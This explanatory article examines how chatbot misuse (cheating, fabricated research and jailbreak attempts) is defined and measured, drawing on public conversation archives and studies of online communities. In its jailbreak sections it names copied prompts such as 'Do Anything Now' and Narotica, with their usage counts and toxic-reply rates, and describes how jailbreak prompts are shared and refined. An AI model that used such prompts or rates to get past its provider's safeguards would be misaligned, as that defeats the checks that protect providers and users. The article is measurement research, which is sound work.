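# How people misuse chatbots: cheating, fabricated research and jailbreak attempts

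## What counts as chatbot misuse, and how it is counted

A chatbot is a program that answers typed requests in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Chatbot misuse is any use that breaks the rules of the company providing the chatbot, or the rules of the setting in which somebody uses the output, such as a course, an exam or a scientific journal. The term also covers fraud and malware. Three kinds of misuse require neither criminal intent nor technical skill, so almost any user can engage in them: cheating on schoolwork, presenting invented research as real, and trying to get a chatbot past the limits its provider has set. Published figures for how often people do these things vary widely, and much of the difference comes from how the misuse is counted.

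### The three patterns

Academic dishonesty means presenting work as one's own, or as genuine, in breach of the rules of a course, an exam or a publication. A common case is a student who has a chatbot write an essay and hands it in as her own. The offence is older than chatbots, and the European Network for Academic Integrity (ENAI) uses one definition to cover both paid ghostwriters and programs: academic work made with "unapproved or undeclared human or technological assistance". Under this definition, approved help still counts if the student doesn't declare it, and declared help still counts if it wasn't approved. The University of Melbourne's guidance page *Unauthorised or undisclosed use of technology (including genAI)* gives the example of a student who is at fault because he puts AI-written material in his assignment without acknowledging it.

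Institutions disagree on whether unauthorised use of AI is a separate offence. *Academic integrity principles and lexicon 2025* (2025), from the Irish quality agency QQI, lists it as a form of academic misconduct, separately from plagiarism and impersonation. The University of Bath's guidance for markers, *What role may GenAI play in academic misconduct or poor academic practice?* (2026), states that such use "is not in itself a type of academic misconduct". Anyone counting misconduct cases across universities will presumably find AI cases listed separately in some records and have to search for them under other headings in others.

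Fabricated research means papers, data or citations that someone presents as real scholarship when the work behind them was not done or does not exist. An everyday example is a researcher who asks a chatbot for ten references to support a paragraph and pastes them all in, although three of the articles do not exist. This overlaps with academic dishonesty (QQI's list also includes fabricated data), but evidence of it appears more in journals than in classrooms.

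Whether the careless researcher has committed misconduct depends on what he knew. In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) covers research funded by the Public Health Service and has applied in full since January 2026. Under this rule, a researcher commits misconduct only if he acts intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* gives the new definition of recklessness as "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". A researcher who knows that chatbots make up references and does not check them would seem to meet that definition, but one who has never heard of the problem might not, even though his paper contains the same three made-up articles.

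The third pattern concerns guardrails, which are the training, filters and account checks that keep a chatbot from giving content its provider disallows. Guardrail probing means testing what a chatbot will refuse, whether or not the user wants the refused content. A teenager who asks for ruder and ruder jokes to find out when the chatbot will refuse is probing. A jailbreak attempt is narrower, because it requires a prompt written to make a chatbot give content it would otherwise refuse. The teenager makes a jailbreak attempt if he gets a refusal and then sends a ready-made prompt copied from a forum.

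The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as an effort to make a system "produce harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons". This is a little too narrow for everyday chatbot use, because providers also refuse requests that most people consider harmless. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits erotic chats, and a user who persuades Claude to have one has bypassed a guardrail without endangering anyone.

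### Two rulebooks

Chatbot providers and schools prohibit some of the same uses, but their rules differ. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "academic dishonesty" without defining it, and Anthropic prohibits submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution", which in practice leaves the teacher to decide what is allowed. A jailbreak attempt aimed at erotica breaks the provider's rules but not a journal's. A student who consults a chatbot in a closed-book exam breaks the exam's rules even if she asks only for the date of a battle. Some users must follow both sets of rules. UC Davis' *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services*, for example, forbid any use that violates either the university's policies or OpenAI's.

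OpenAI and universities can also impose separate penalties, such as cutting off an account or failing an essay. OpenAI states that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations", so a use the company tolerates may still be misconduct elsewhere.

Providers also keep revising their rules. OpenAI's changelog lists five revisions since the start of 2023, the latest in force from November 20, 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates Anthropic's current version to November 12. Counts of "policy violations" from 2023 and 2026 are therefore based on different rules.

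### The layers of guardrails

Providers use several layers of safeguards so that if one fails, another may work. The developer first trains the model, through rewards and corrections, to decline certain requests by itself. Providers then add classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as allowed and disallowed, to check what the user types, what the model writes, or both. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude, each used to detect one kind of violation during the conversation. When a classifier flags a conversation, the company can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. Providers can also act against accounts, with measures ranging from warnings and usage limits to suspension and termination.

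Each layer misses some misuse and blocks some legitimate use. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse but vulnerable to some attacks, and say that enforcement against users can hinder legitimate safety research. A model may refuse a request that its provider's rules allow (an over-refusal), and a filter may flag an innocent conversation (a false positive). Anthropic tells its users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", so the number of blocked messages is a poor measure of misuse.

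### The same words, different acts

The same request to a chatbot can be cheating or legitimate use. Three people could type "write an essay on the causes of the First World War" and get much the same essay. A student who submits it as her own work is cheating. A student on another course may be allowed to submit it if he discloses that he used AI; at the University of Melbourne, acceptable use of AI varies by discipline, subject and even assessment task. A teacher may want a mediocre example for the class to critique.

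A transcript seldom shows which kind of user was typing. When Anthropic studied students' use of Claude, its researchers found it difficult to draw a firm line between learning and cheating without the context of each conversation, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*. In *Anthropic Education Report*, a blog note on the study, Downes wondered whether the sample also included a fair number of teachers, since some of the requests looked like teaching tasks.

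For an August 2025 report on educators, Anthropic kept only conversations involving tasks that suggested the user was an educator, such as writing a syllabus or grading assignments. That left about 74,000 conversations, of which 57% concerned curriculum development. These were only about 1.5% of the conversations from higher-education email addresses, which implies a pool of nearly five million. The rest could have come from students, lecturers or finance staff.

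Style of use is also weak evidence of misuse. A direct request, which asks for an answer or a finished text with little further exchange, can come from a student taking a shortcut or a teacher who wants a specimen essay. Jailbreak attempts pose a milder form of the same problem. Anthropic bans them "without prior authorization", but an authorized tester may send exactly the same words as an unauthorized user. In both cases, whether the request is misuse depends on permission given outside the conversation.

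### What to count

Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages in which a behaviour occurs, and the choice among the three can change which of two behaviours looks more common. Suppose a service has 100 users, who each hold ten conversations and send five messages in each. Ten students each use a single message to have the chatbot write an essay they should have written themselves. Two other users start every conversation with a jailbreak attempt. Cheating then involves more users than jailbreaking does (10% against 2%), but it occurs in fewer conversations (1% against 2%) and fewer messages (0.2% against 0.4%).

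| Share of | Essay cheating | Jailbreak attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 users | 10% | 2% |
| 1,000 conversations | 1% | 2% |
| 5,000 messages | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Five times as many users cheat as jailbreak, but cheating accounts for half as many conversations or messages as jailbreaking. Surveys tend to count users and chat logs tend to count conversations or messages, so comparing a survey's cheating rate with a log's jailbreak rate tells us little.

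The effect is smaller in real data. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran two detectors over 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a public site where people compare chatbots. They looked for insults, threats and pressure aimed at the model, including jailbreak attempts, and for requests for toxic content. At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages but 6.82% of conversations, because a single flagged message is enough to mark a whole conversation. They couldn't calculate a rate per user because the archive has no user identifiers. Counts also depend on how repeated prompts are treated, since the 6,403 messages that matched the jailbreak patterns contained only 2,199 distinct texts. Counting every message gives a better idea of how often people attempt jailbreaks, while counting distinct texts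 gives a better idea of how many different prompts they use.

Studies also differ in what they treat as a sign of misuse. A survey can ask students why they used a chatbot. Software that scans transcripts can only examine wording, and its results depend on which wording it looks for. Zeng and colleagues used two detectors, a list of hostile and coercive phrases and OpenAI's moderation filter, which looks for toxic content. Of the 31,755 messages that matched the phrase list, the filter marked only about 10% as harassment or hate. Jailbreak attempts and requests for racist jokes can both be politely worded. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a moderation filter alone misses most coercive misuse.

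Other studies measure outcomes, such as a misconduct finding, a retracted paper or a successful jailbreak. Jailbreak studies usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the study counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often cannot support the comparisons people draw from them, because studies differ in which requests they try, who or what judges success, and how they add up repeated tries. They liken these comparisons to setting three-year survival under one medical treatment against two-year survival under another.

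The way a study adds up attempts can affect its reported success rate more than anything else. Suppose a prompt works one time in ten. A study that tries it once per request will report 10%. Another study, using the same prompt and chatbot, that tries it twenty times per request and counts the request as a success if any try works will report about 88%, provided the tries are independent (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

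### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good classifier gives a misleading count when misuse is rare. Suppose 5,000 of a company's 1,000,000 conversations (0.5%) are misuse, and its classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 14,450 conversations, nearly three times the true number, and 9,950 of them would not be misuse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
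| Misuse | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Everything else | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 14,450 flags are correct, about 31%. An analyst who treated the share of flagged conversations as the rate of misuse would report 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. A company that warned every flagged user would mostly be warning innocent people.

The problem comes from the base rate, which is how common misuse is. On a test set that is half misuse, about 99% of the same classifier's flags would be right. A balanced test set like this reveals little about how many wrong flags a moderator will face when harm is rare, so *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text filter, also reports the share of correct flags at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%.

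An analyst who knows the classifier's error rates can estimate the true rate of misuse by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share flagged, then dividing by the catch rate minus the false-positive rate: (1.445% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.5%. But a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate substantially. If the analyst believes the rate is 1.2% when it is really 1%, the estimate drops to 0.28%, little more than half the true figure.

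Zeng and colleagues made this kind of correction by checking samples of flagged messages. A narrower version of their combined measure, which left out flags for sexual, violent and self-harm content, flagged 3.0% of user messages. After allowing for false positives, they put mistreatment of the chatbot at 0.90%. The correction doesn't account for missed cases. When one of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, 4 were missed cases. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the detectors miss many cases.

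### Kinds of evidence and their blind spots

Bengio and colleagues observe that, for most risks, there is only limited systematic data on how common AI-related harms are. Evidence on the three patterns covered here comes from six kinds of source, all of them incomplete.

| Evidence | What it can show | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Public archives of conversations | What people typed and what came back | Who they were, and what they did with the answer; visitors to a test site are not typical users |
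| Observation of online communities | Which jailbreak prompts people share and discuss | Everyone who tries one without posting about it |
| Companies' analyses of their own traffic | Patterns across very many conversations | The purpose of a request, and anything done on a rival's chatbot; outsiders cannot check the data |
| Surveys | What people say they did, and why | Forgetting, shame, and differences in how people read the question |
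| Student transcripts, submitted work and misconduct records | What known students did in a known course | Students outside the group studied, and cheating that nobody caught |
| Studies of the published literature | Invented references and traces of machine writing in papers | Fabrication that leaves no trace; honest use of AI for editing can look similar |

Survey researchers have ways to reduce misreporting. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Education, two researchers who run anonymous surveys of students said they ask about particular acts, such as copying material word for word for an assignment in the past month, and never ask "Do you cheat?" Students in follow-up groups found the results accurate, and one of the researchers thought that, if anything, students under-report.

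Even carefully worded surveys can be published long after the students answer them. Kapoor, writing for the University of California, describes what was then the largest study of undergraduates' use of generative AI. More than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities responded in the spring of 2024, and *Science* published the results about two years later, in May 2026.

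## Public archives of chatbot conversations

Chatbot companies keep their users' conversations private, so outside researchers have had to collect their own. The usual method is to run a free chatbot and publish what people type into it. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the best-known archive, *WildChat*, this way. They put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models and data. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Anyone could use them without paying or opening an account, after agreeing on two successive screens that the researchers could collect and publish the conversation.

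Between April 2023 and May 2024 the researchers gathered 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. The number of addresses is only a rough count of users, because one person may use WildChat on several internet connections and a family may share one. Before publication the researchers removed names, phone numbers and similar details, and replaced each address with a code. The codes let others see which conversations probably came from the same user.

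Two other archives from 2023 come from a site where visitors could try 25 models and compare two side by side. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations held there between April and August 2023. Visitors accepted terms of use that allowed publication. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) sampled about 10,000 opening messages in English from the same site and checked by hand every message that an automatic filter hadn't classified as harmless.

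Developers have since replaced the models in all three archives, so any success rate from these conversations describes the guardrails of 2023 and early 2024. People's requests may have changed less.

### What the filters flagged

Zhao and colleagues checked WildChat for toxicity with OpenAI's moderation filter and Detoxify, an open-source program that scores each text from 0 to 1. At least one of them flagged 10.46% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73%, little more than a third as many. When the researchers read examples that only one program had flagged, most turned out to be toxic. This suggests that each program misses many toxic messages and that the higher figure is closer to the true rate. But the researchers had set Detoxify to flag anything scoring above 0.1, and a higher threshold would have flagged fewer messages.

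Sexual content accounts for 88.51% of the user messages in WildChat that OpenAI's filter flagged as toxic. For *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a language model to classify the archive's 573,453 English conversations. It labelled 57,724 (10%) as sexually explicit. About 90% of these were also fiction, a category that included roleplay and stories about characters from existing books and films. The typical toxic message in WildChat is therefore probably a request for an erotic story, rather than an insult or a request for help with a crime. Whether such a request is misuse depends on the provider's rules.

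The 10% figure may be slightly low. In a test on 300 conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model identified 69% of the explicit ones, and 84% of the conversations it labelled explicit were correctly labelled. Correcting for both errors gives about 12% (10% × 0.84 ÷ 0.69), but this estimate is uncertain because a sample of 300 contains only a few dozen explicit conversations.

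These figures count conversations rather than people. Among users who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. One of them asked for a story about a Los Angeles news editor who travels back to the 1990s in more than 30 similar conversations. When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction in the archive fell from 34% to 7.1%. If explicit conversations are equally concentrated, their share would fall from 10% to about 2%.

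### The fall in toxic replies

In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged a larger share of the chatbots' replies than of the users' messages. After June this reversed, and the share of toxic replies dropped sharply. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a model update that OpenAI released on June 27.

A later analysis of the same archive gives some support for this. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, found that the toxicity of users' messages stayed roughly level over the whole period, so a drop in toxic requests doesn't explain why the replies became cleaner.

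But at almost the same time, Zhao and colleagues ran short of money and suspended their GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023, which changed the mix of models and perhaps of visitors. The update still looks like the better explanation, because toxic replies did not return to their old level when GPT-4 came back. Creo and colleagues found only a slight rise, in the archive's last month. Comparing only GPT-3.5 conversations from before and after the update would be a cleaner test.

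### Seven copied jailbreak prompts

Many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat are exact copies of texts that circulate online. Zhao and colleagues counted how often each of the seven most common prompts appeared, how many users sent it, and how often the reply was toxic. The table adds the average number of uses per user.

| Prompt's nickname | Times used | Users | Uses per user | Toxic replies |
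|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.82% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.83% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.34% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.91% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.78% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.42% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.16% |

The seven prompts occur 9,845 times in total, so they appear in at most about 0.95% of the archive's conversations. The share is lower if some users sent them several times in one conversation. At most 1,297 users, or 0.6% of the IP addresses, sent any of them, and the true number is smaller if some users tried more than one. The rate for all jailbreak attempts could be higher, because these figures leave out rarer copied prompts and anything that users wrote themselves.

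Narotica is the most used prompt, but "Do Anything Now" attracted two and a half times as many people, most of whom gave up or moved on after a few tries. The three prompts with sexual nicknames (Narotica, NsfwGPT and EroticaChan) account for about two thirds of all uses. This fits the filters' results for the whole archive.

Zhao and colleagues call the last column a success rate, and weighted by use it averages about 52%, but success means only that one of the two classifiers flagged the reply as toxic. If a user pastes in "Do Anything Now" and gets a stock tip that the chatbot would normally decline to give, the guardrail has failed, but the attempt counts as a failure because the reply contains nothing toxic. This may be why the rate for that prompt is so low. The measure favors prompts for erotica, since a reply that does what the user wants is the sort of text the classifiers flag.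 The column therefore doesn't show which prompt was best at getting past the guardrails. Timing could also distort the rates, because a prompt that was mostly popular before the June update faced weaker guardrails than one that spread later.

### Different models, different attempts

WildChat covers only OpenAI's models. LMSYS-Chat-1M is more useful for comparing guardrails, because the same site offered models with and without safety training. Zheng and colleagues counted an "attempt" whenever OpenAI's filter flagged a user's message anywhere in a conversation, and a "success" whenever it flagged a reply. They counted the two separately, so a success need not follow an attempt, and the last column below is a ratio, not a true success rate.

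| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Attempts as share of conversations | Successes | Successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8% | 6,721 | 95 |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2% | 13,463 | 85 |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 4.9% | 2,112 | 69 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3% | 94 | 54 |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0% | 109 | 30 |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5% | 18 | 23 |
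| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8% | 53 | 6 |

Vicuna and Alpaca, open models with no safety training, produced flagged replies far more readily than the others. More surprisingly, nearly a quarter of the conversations with Vicuna-33B count as attempts, against 2% to 5% for the other six models in the table. People who wanted erotica may have discovered that this model would write it and kept using it. Or a handful of users may have sent it the same few prompts thousands of times. Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicates, and their published data have no user codes, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. In either case, the rate of "attempts" depends partly on how readily the model complies, and a chatbot with good guardrails may receive fewer attempts because people go elsewhere.

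Zheng and colleagues also gave each model the same 50 jailbreak conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged the replies in 16% of cases for Llama-2-13B-chat, 18% for Claude 2, 34% for both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, 66% for a version of Vicuna-13B and 74% for Alpaca. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on these identical prompts, so it presumably looks much safer in the table because people asked the two models different things.

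All these counts rely on a filter that misses most of what it is supposed to find. In ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues labelled 7.18% of 10,166 opening messages as toxic. They labelled 1.78% as jailbreaking, meaning that the user deliberately tried to trick the chatbot into toxic output with text that might look harmless. When they tested OpenAI's filter on half of these messages, it caught 11.7% of the toxic ones and 10.5% of the jailbreak attempts. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that the filter marked only about a tenth of hostile and coercive messages. At that rate, the filter would flag about 1% of messages in a sample where Lin and colleagues found 7%. Zheng and colleagues, whose filter flagged 5% of conversations, expected the real share of harmful conversations to be higher.

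ToxicChat's 1.78% is probably the best estimate of jailbreak attempts in any of the 2023 archives, since people labelled more than half of the messages by hand. An automatic filter marked the rest as harmless and may have missed some politely worded attempts. The figure also covers only one demonstration site in April 2023 and excludes anything a user tried after the first message.

### Are jailbreak attempts unusually elaborate?

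Researchers often describe jailbreaking as an arms race, in which users write increasingly sophisticated prompts to get past improving guardrails. Creo and colleagues looked for signs of this in 2,224,629 conversations. About 90% came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and the rest from four smaller collections, including two from contests at the hacker conference DEF CON.

The researchers sorted the conversations by toxicity scores. The scores for LMSYS-Chat-1M came from OpenAI's filter, and those for most of the other collections came from Detoxify. They labeled a conversation an unsuccessful jailbreak if only the user's side was toxic (73,941 conversations), a successful jailbreak if both sides were toxic (36,288), and normal otherwise. They then measured the complexity of users' messages in a sample of 103,981 conversations in a dozen ways, such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability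 and how far a compression program could shrink the text.

The jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chat. Of 36 comparisons, 33 showed a negligible difference. The largest difference was in the length of user messages. A randomly chosen successful attempt has longer ones than a randomly chosen normal conversation about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Creo and colleagues looked for a long tail of rare, extremely elaborate attempts and did not find one. They conclude that human ingenuity puts a practical limit on jailbreaks, and that defences are improving while attacks are not.

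This conclusion is hard to accept because the paper counts any conversation with a toxic user message as a jailbreak attempt, whatever the user was trying to do. By this test, 110,229 conversations (5%) are jailbreak attempts. They include conversations in which a user insults the chatbot or asks outright for an erotic story, neither of which requires an elaborate prompt. In ToxicChat, toxic messages were about four times as common as jailbreak attempts, so the "jailbreak" group probably consists mainly of people who simply asked for something crude.

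A politely worded jailbreak prompt doesn't register as toxic, so it ends up among the normal conversations. This mistake and the opposite one, putting plain requests in the jailbreak group, both make the two groups look more alike than they are.

The sample may also overrepresent conversations from DEF CON. Creo and colleagues drew it as evenly as they could from the six collections, so DEF CON conversations could make up as much as a third of it, although they are under 4% of the six collections combined. The DEF CON contestants were invited to break the chatbots, so their attempts were not misuse. Creo and colleagues read some of these conversations and found that most were general knowledge questions and tests of what the system could do, not jailbreak attempts.

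Even with a better definition, the complexity of a text would be a poor measure of the user's cleverness, because a user can paste in somebody else's long prompt and a short, plain question can be cunning. The study does show that toxic requests are mostly ordinary in style. Researchers could test the claim about jailbreaks by comparing ordinary chat with the 9,845 copied prompts in WildChat or the messages that Lin and colleagues labelled by hand.

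### Homework in WildChat

The archives contain much less evidence about cheating. Willison writes in *What do people really ask chatbots?* that Washington Post reporters Jeremy Merrill and Rachel Lerman classified 18% of a random sample of 458 WildChat queries as homework help. Only creative writing and roleplay had a larger share, at 21%. Given the sample size, the true share of homework help could be from about 14% to 22%.

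The 18% for homework help includes legitimate study as well as cheating, so it is closer to an upper limit on cheating than an estimate of it, at least for schoolwork the reporters could recognise.

The Post's analysis put sexual requests at 7% of conversations, according to VICE. Gupta and colleagues found 10% with a different method and a larger set of conversations.

### How typical are the volunteers?

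Researchers told the Post that WildChat's conversations were "largely representative" of how people use chatbots, according to beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, which reproduces part of the article. Zhao and colleagues were more cautious about their own archive. They noted that Hugging Face attracts people who work with computers, and that members of several Reddit forums where links to the free chatbots had spread may be overrepresented. They also thought anonymity might attract people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a service that requires registration.

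In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared a larger, later release of WildChat with records from about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024, and concluded that WildChat does not represent typical use. WildChat's users resemble Copilot's most active users more than its occasional ones. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and only 3.5% of Copilot ones. This difference matters for estimates of misuse because so much of WildChat's toxic material is fiction, and an archive with too much creative writing probably has too much erotica as well.

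Copilot isn't a neutral basis for comparison, though, because it was attached to a search engine, and about half or more of its use was looking up simple facts. ChatGPT users may well fall somewhere in between.

OpenAI can judge this better because it can compare WildChat with its own traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did so in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, while studying how to forecast a new model's failures. For each of three models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), they took 100,000 WildChat conversations, removed the chatbot's last reply and had the new model write another. A second model graded the new replies for about 20 kinds of failure, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. The researchers compared these failure rates with those in ChatGPT conversations after each model's release.

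On average, the WildChat estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44. If a failure occurred in 0.1% of conversations, an error of this size would put the estimate at 0.04% or 0.24%. Starting from recent ChatGPT conversations instead of WildChat reduced the average error to a factor of 1.75. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would have a given kind of failure less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

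Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models, partly to see whether outside researchers could use WildChat for their own checks. The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about eleven. Errors were about 37 times as large for failures connected with tools and long tasks as for other failures. This is unsurprising, since two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

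These tests measure how often models fail, not how often people misuse them. But the two are connected for some kinds of failure, because a chatbot seldom writes erotica, for example, unless someone asks for it. If WildChat had fifty times too many requests for one kind of forbidden content, the forecast for that kind would presumably have been far off. Williams and colleagues found that most categories had average errors below a factor of three, which is weak evidence that WildChat's mix of requests is not wildly different from that of ordinary ChatGPT users. An error of two or three times is still large for anyone who wants to know whether 1% or 3% of conversations involve a jailbreak attempt.

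The set of ChatGPT conversations in the comparison was also incomplete. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out Temporary Chats, which seem a likely choice for anyone who wants to keep a conversation private.

### Newer archives

The larger release of WildChat, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and so includes conversations with later models. Hicke and Tomlinson classified its conversations by topic and purpose but did not measure misuse. They found that the number of conversations rises sharply in the later part of the archive because of huge batches of prompts built on identical templates, for tasks such as translating text or picking out names. These prompts seem to come from programs rather than people chatting, so Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything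 from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis. Including these batches in a study of misuse would make any kind of human misuse seem rarer than it was.

Most chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched web archives for these links and collected 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, from April 2023 to October 2025. OpenAI's filter flagged 2.9% of the user messages, compared with 6.05% in WildChat.

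This does not mean that users have become better behaved. People decide whether to share a conversation after it is over, and Yan and colleagues think they leave out those they consider inappropriate, so an archive of shared conversations probably understates misuse. WildChat probably overstates it, because its visitors consented before they started and used the site anonymously.

*sharetrawl* is a larger collection of the same kind, and its maintainers update it weekly. In September 2026 it held 244,484 shared conversations from nine services, of which 104,778 dated from 2026, making it the most current of these archives by a clear margin. A cheap model reads each conversation, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, then scores any that look suspicious. It flagged 6.15% as harmful. The table compares these results with those of Yan and colleagues for the five services both cover.

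| Service | User messages flagged (to 2025) | Replies flagged (to 2025) | Conversations flagged as harmful (to 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.0% | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 2.7% | 3.1% | 7.3% |
| ChatGPT | 2.8% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Perplexity | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Grok ranks highest and Perplexity lowest on every measure. However, the two collections overlap, since nearly a third of the links in *sharetrawl* came from the earlier one. The figures for Claude in the first two columns come from only 946 conversations. A service's rate depends on its guardrails, but also on who uses it and what they share.

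The newer collection also differs in the kind of harm flagged. About 84% of its flagged conversations are labeled "misinformation" and only 13% "sexual", whereas nearly nine tenths of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged in WildChat were sexual. Much of this difference must come from the labels, since OpenAI's filter had no misinformation category in 2023. The graders also read both sides of the conversation, so they could label a conversation "misinformation" because the chatbot got its facts wrong in answer to an innocent question.

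Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 1,173 conversations as involving a jailbreak, which is 0.48% of those scored. This is the only figure for jailbreaking in these archives that covers current models, and it is about a quarter of ToxicChat's 1.78%. The difference is not good evidence of a decline, because ToxicChat relied largely on human judgement of opening messages on an anonymous site, while the newer figure comes from a model labelling whole conversations that people chose to publish. The maintainers say that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". Successful jailbreaks may fit that description, but refused attempts probably don't, and students who have had a chatbot write their essays have good reason not to post the link.

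Even within this one collection, the share of texts flagged depends heavily on the classifier. The maintainers ran several classifiers over individual messages and replies. Detoxify, at a threshold of 0.5, flagged 1.69%, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 4.80%.

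## Online communities that share jailbreak prompts

Many of the people who sent "Do Anything Now" to WildChat had probably copied it from a forum. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began posting jailbreak prompts on Reddit, a site of topic forums called subreddits, and on Discord, a chat service with groups called servers that people join by invitation. Researchers can learn from these posts who writes the prompts, how they spread from site to site, and sometimes why people bother, which they can't learn from chat archives. But they can't tell from a post how many people used the prompt.

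### Collecting prompts from 14 sources

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out the first large study of jailbreak prompts shared online, *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts between December 2022 and December 2023 from three subreddits, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets.

The researchers relied mostly on users to label the prompts. They counted a prompt on FlowGPT, the largest of the three websites, as a jailbreak prompt if its poster had tagged it "jailbreak". They automatically counted every prompt on JailbreakChat, a site devoted to jailbreak prompts, and on the subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak. This produced 1,405 jailbreak prompts.

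| Platform | Prompts collected | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord | 1,106 | 469 |
| Websites | 12,763 | 509 |
| Existing datasets | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 15,140 | 1,405 |

Jailbreaks made up 9% of the prompts overall, but this share depends on the choice of sources and means little by itself. Two general prompt websites supplied nearly 90% of the ordinary prompts, while all 176 prompts from r/ChatGPT, a forum with 2.3 million members, counted as jailbreaks.

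To check the tags, three people each read 200 of the jailbreak prompts and 200 of the others and sorted them again. Their agreement was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.925 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). This kappa measures only how far the three agreed with one another, so it doesn't show how many of the original tags were correct.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, were less satisfied with the labels. To collect examples for training a program to detect jailbreak attempts, they reviewed 2,674 prompts marked as jailbreaks in a larger version of the same data. They removed 1,036 (39%), all from FlowGPT, as role-plays written for a single purpose, often long stories meant to draw explicit content out of weakly protected models. After sorting the rest, mostly by hand, they confirmed only about 900 as general-purpose jailbreaks, which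 a user can combine with any forbidden request.

This stricter count leaves out some real jailbreak attempts, such as a role-play that is written to get erotica from a chatbot that would refuse a plain request but is useless for anything else. Still, the recheck shows that users tag very different things as "jailbreaks", from reusable tools to a single erotic scenario.

### One-time posters and regulars

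Shen and colleagues identified 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, and 632 of them (79%) did so only once. Another 28 accounts (3%) kept refining and posting prompts for more than 100 days. They averaged nine prompts each, or about 250 in all, which was 18% of the total. The most prolific account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days in 2023 and adapted its methods from GPT-3.5 to newer models as they came out.

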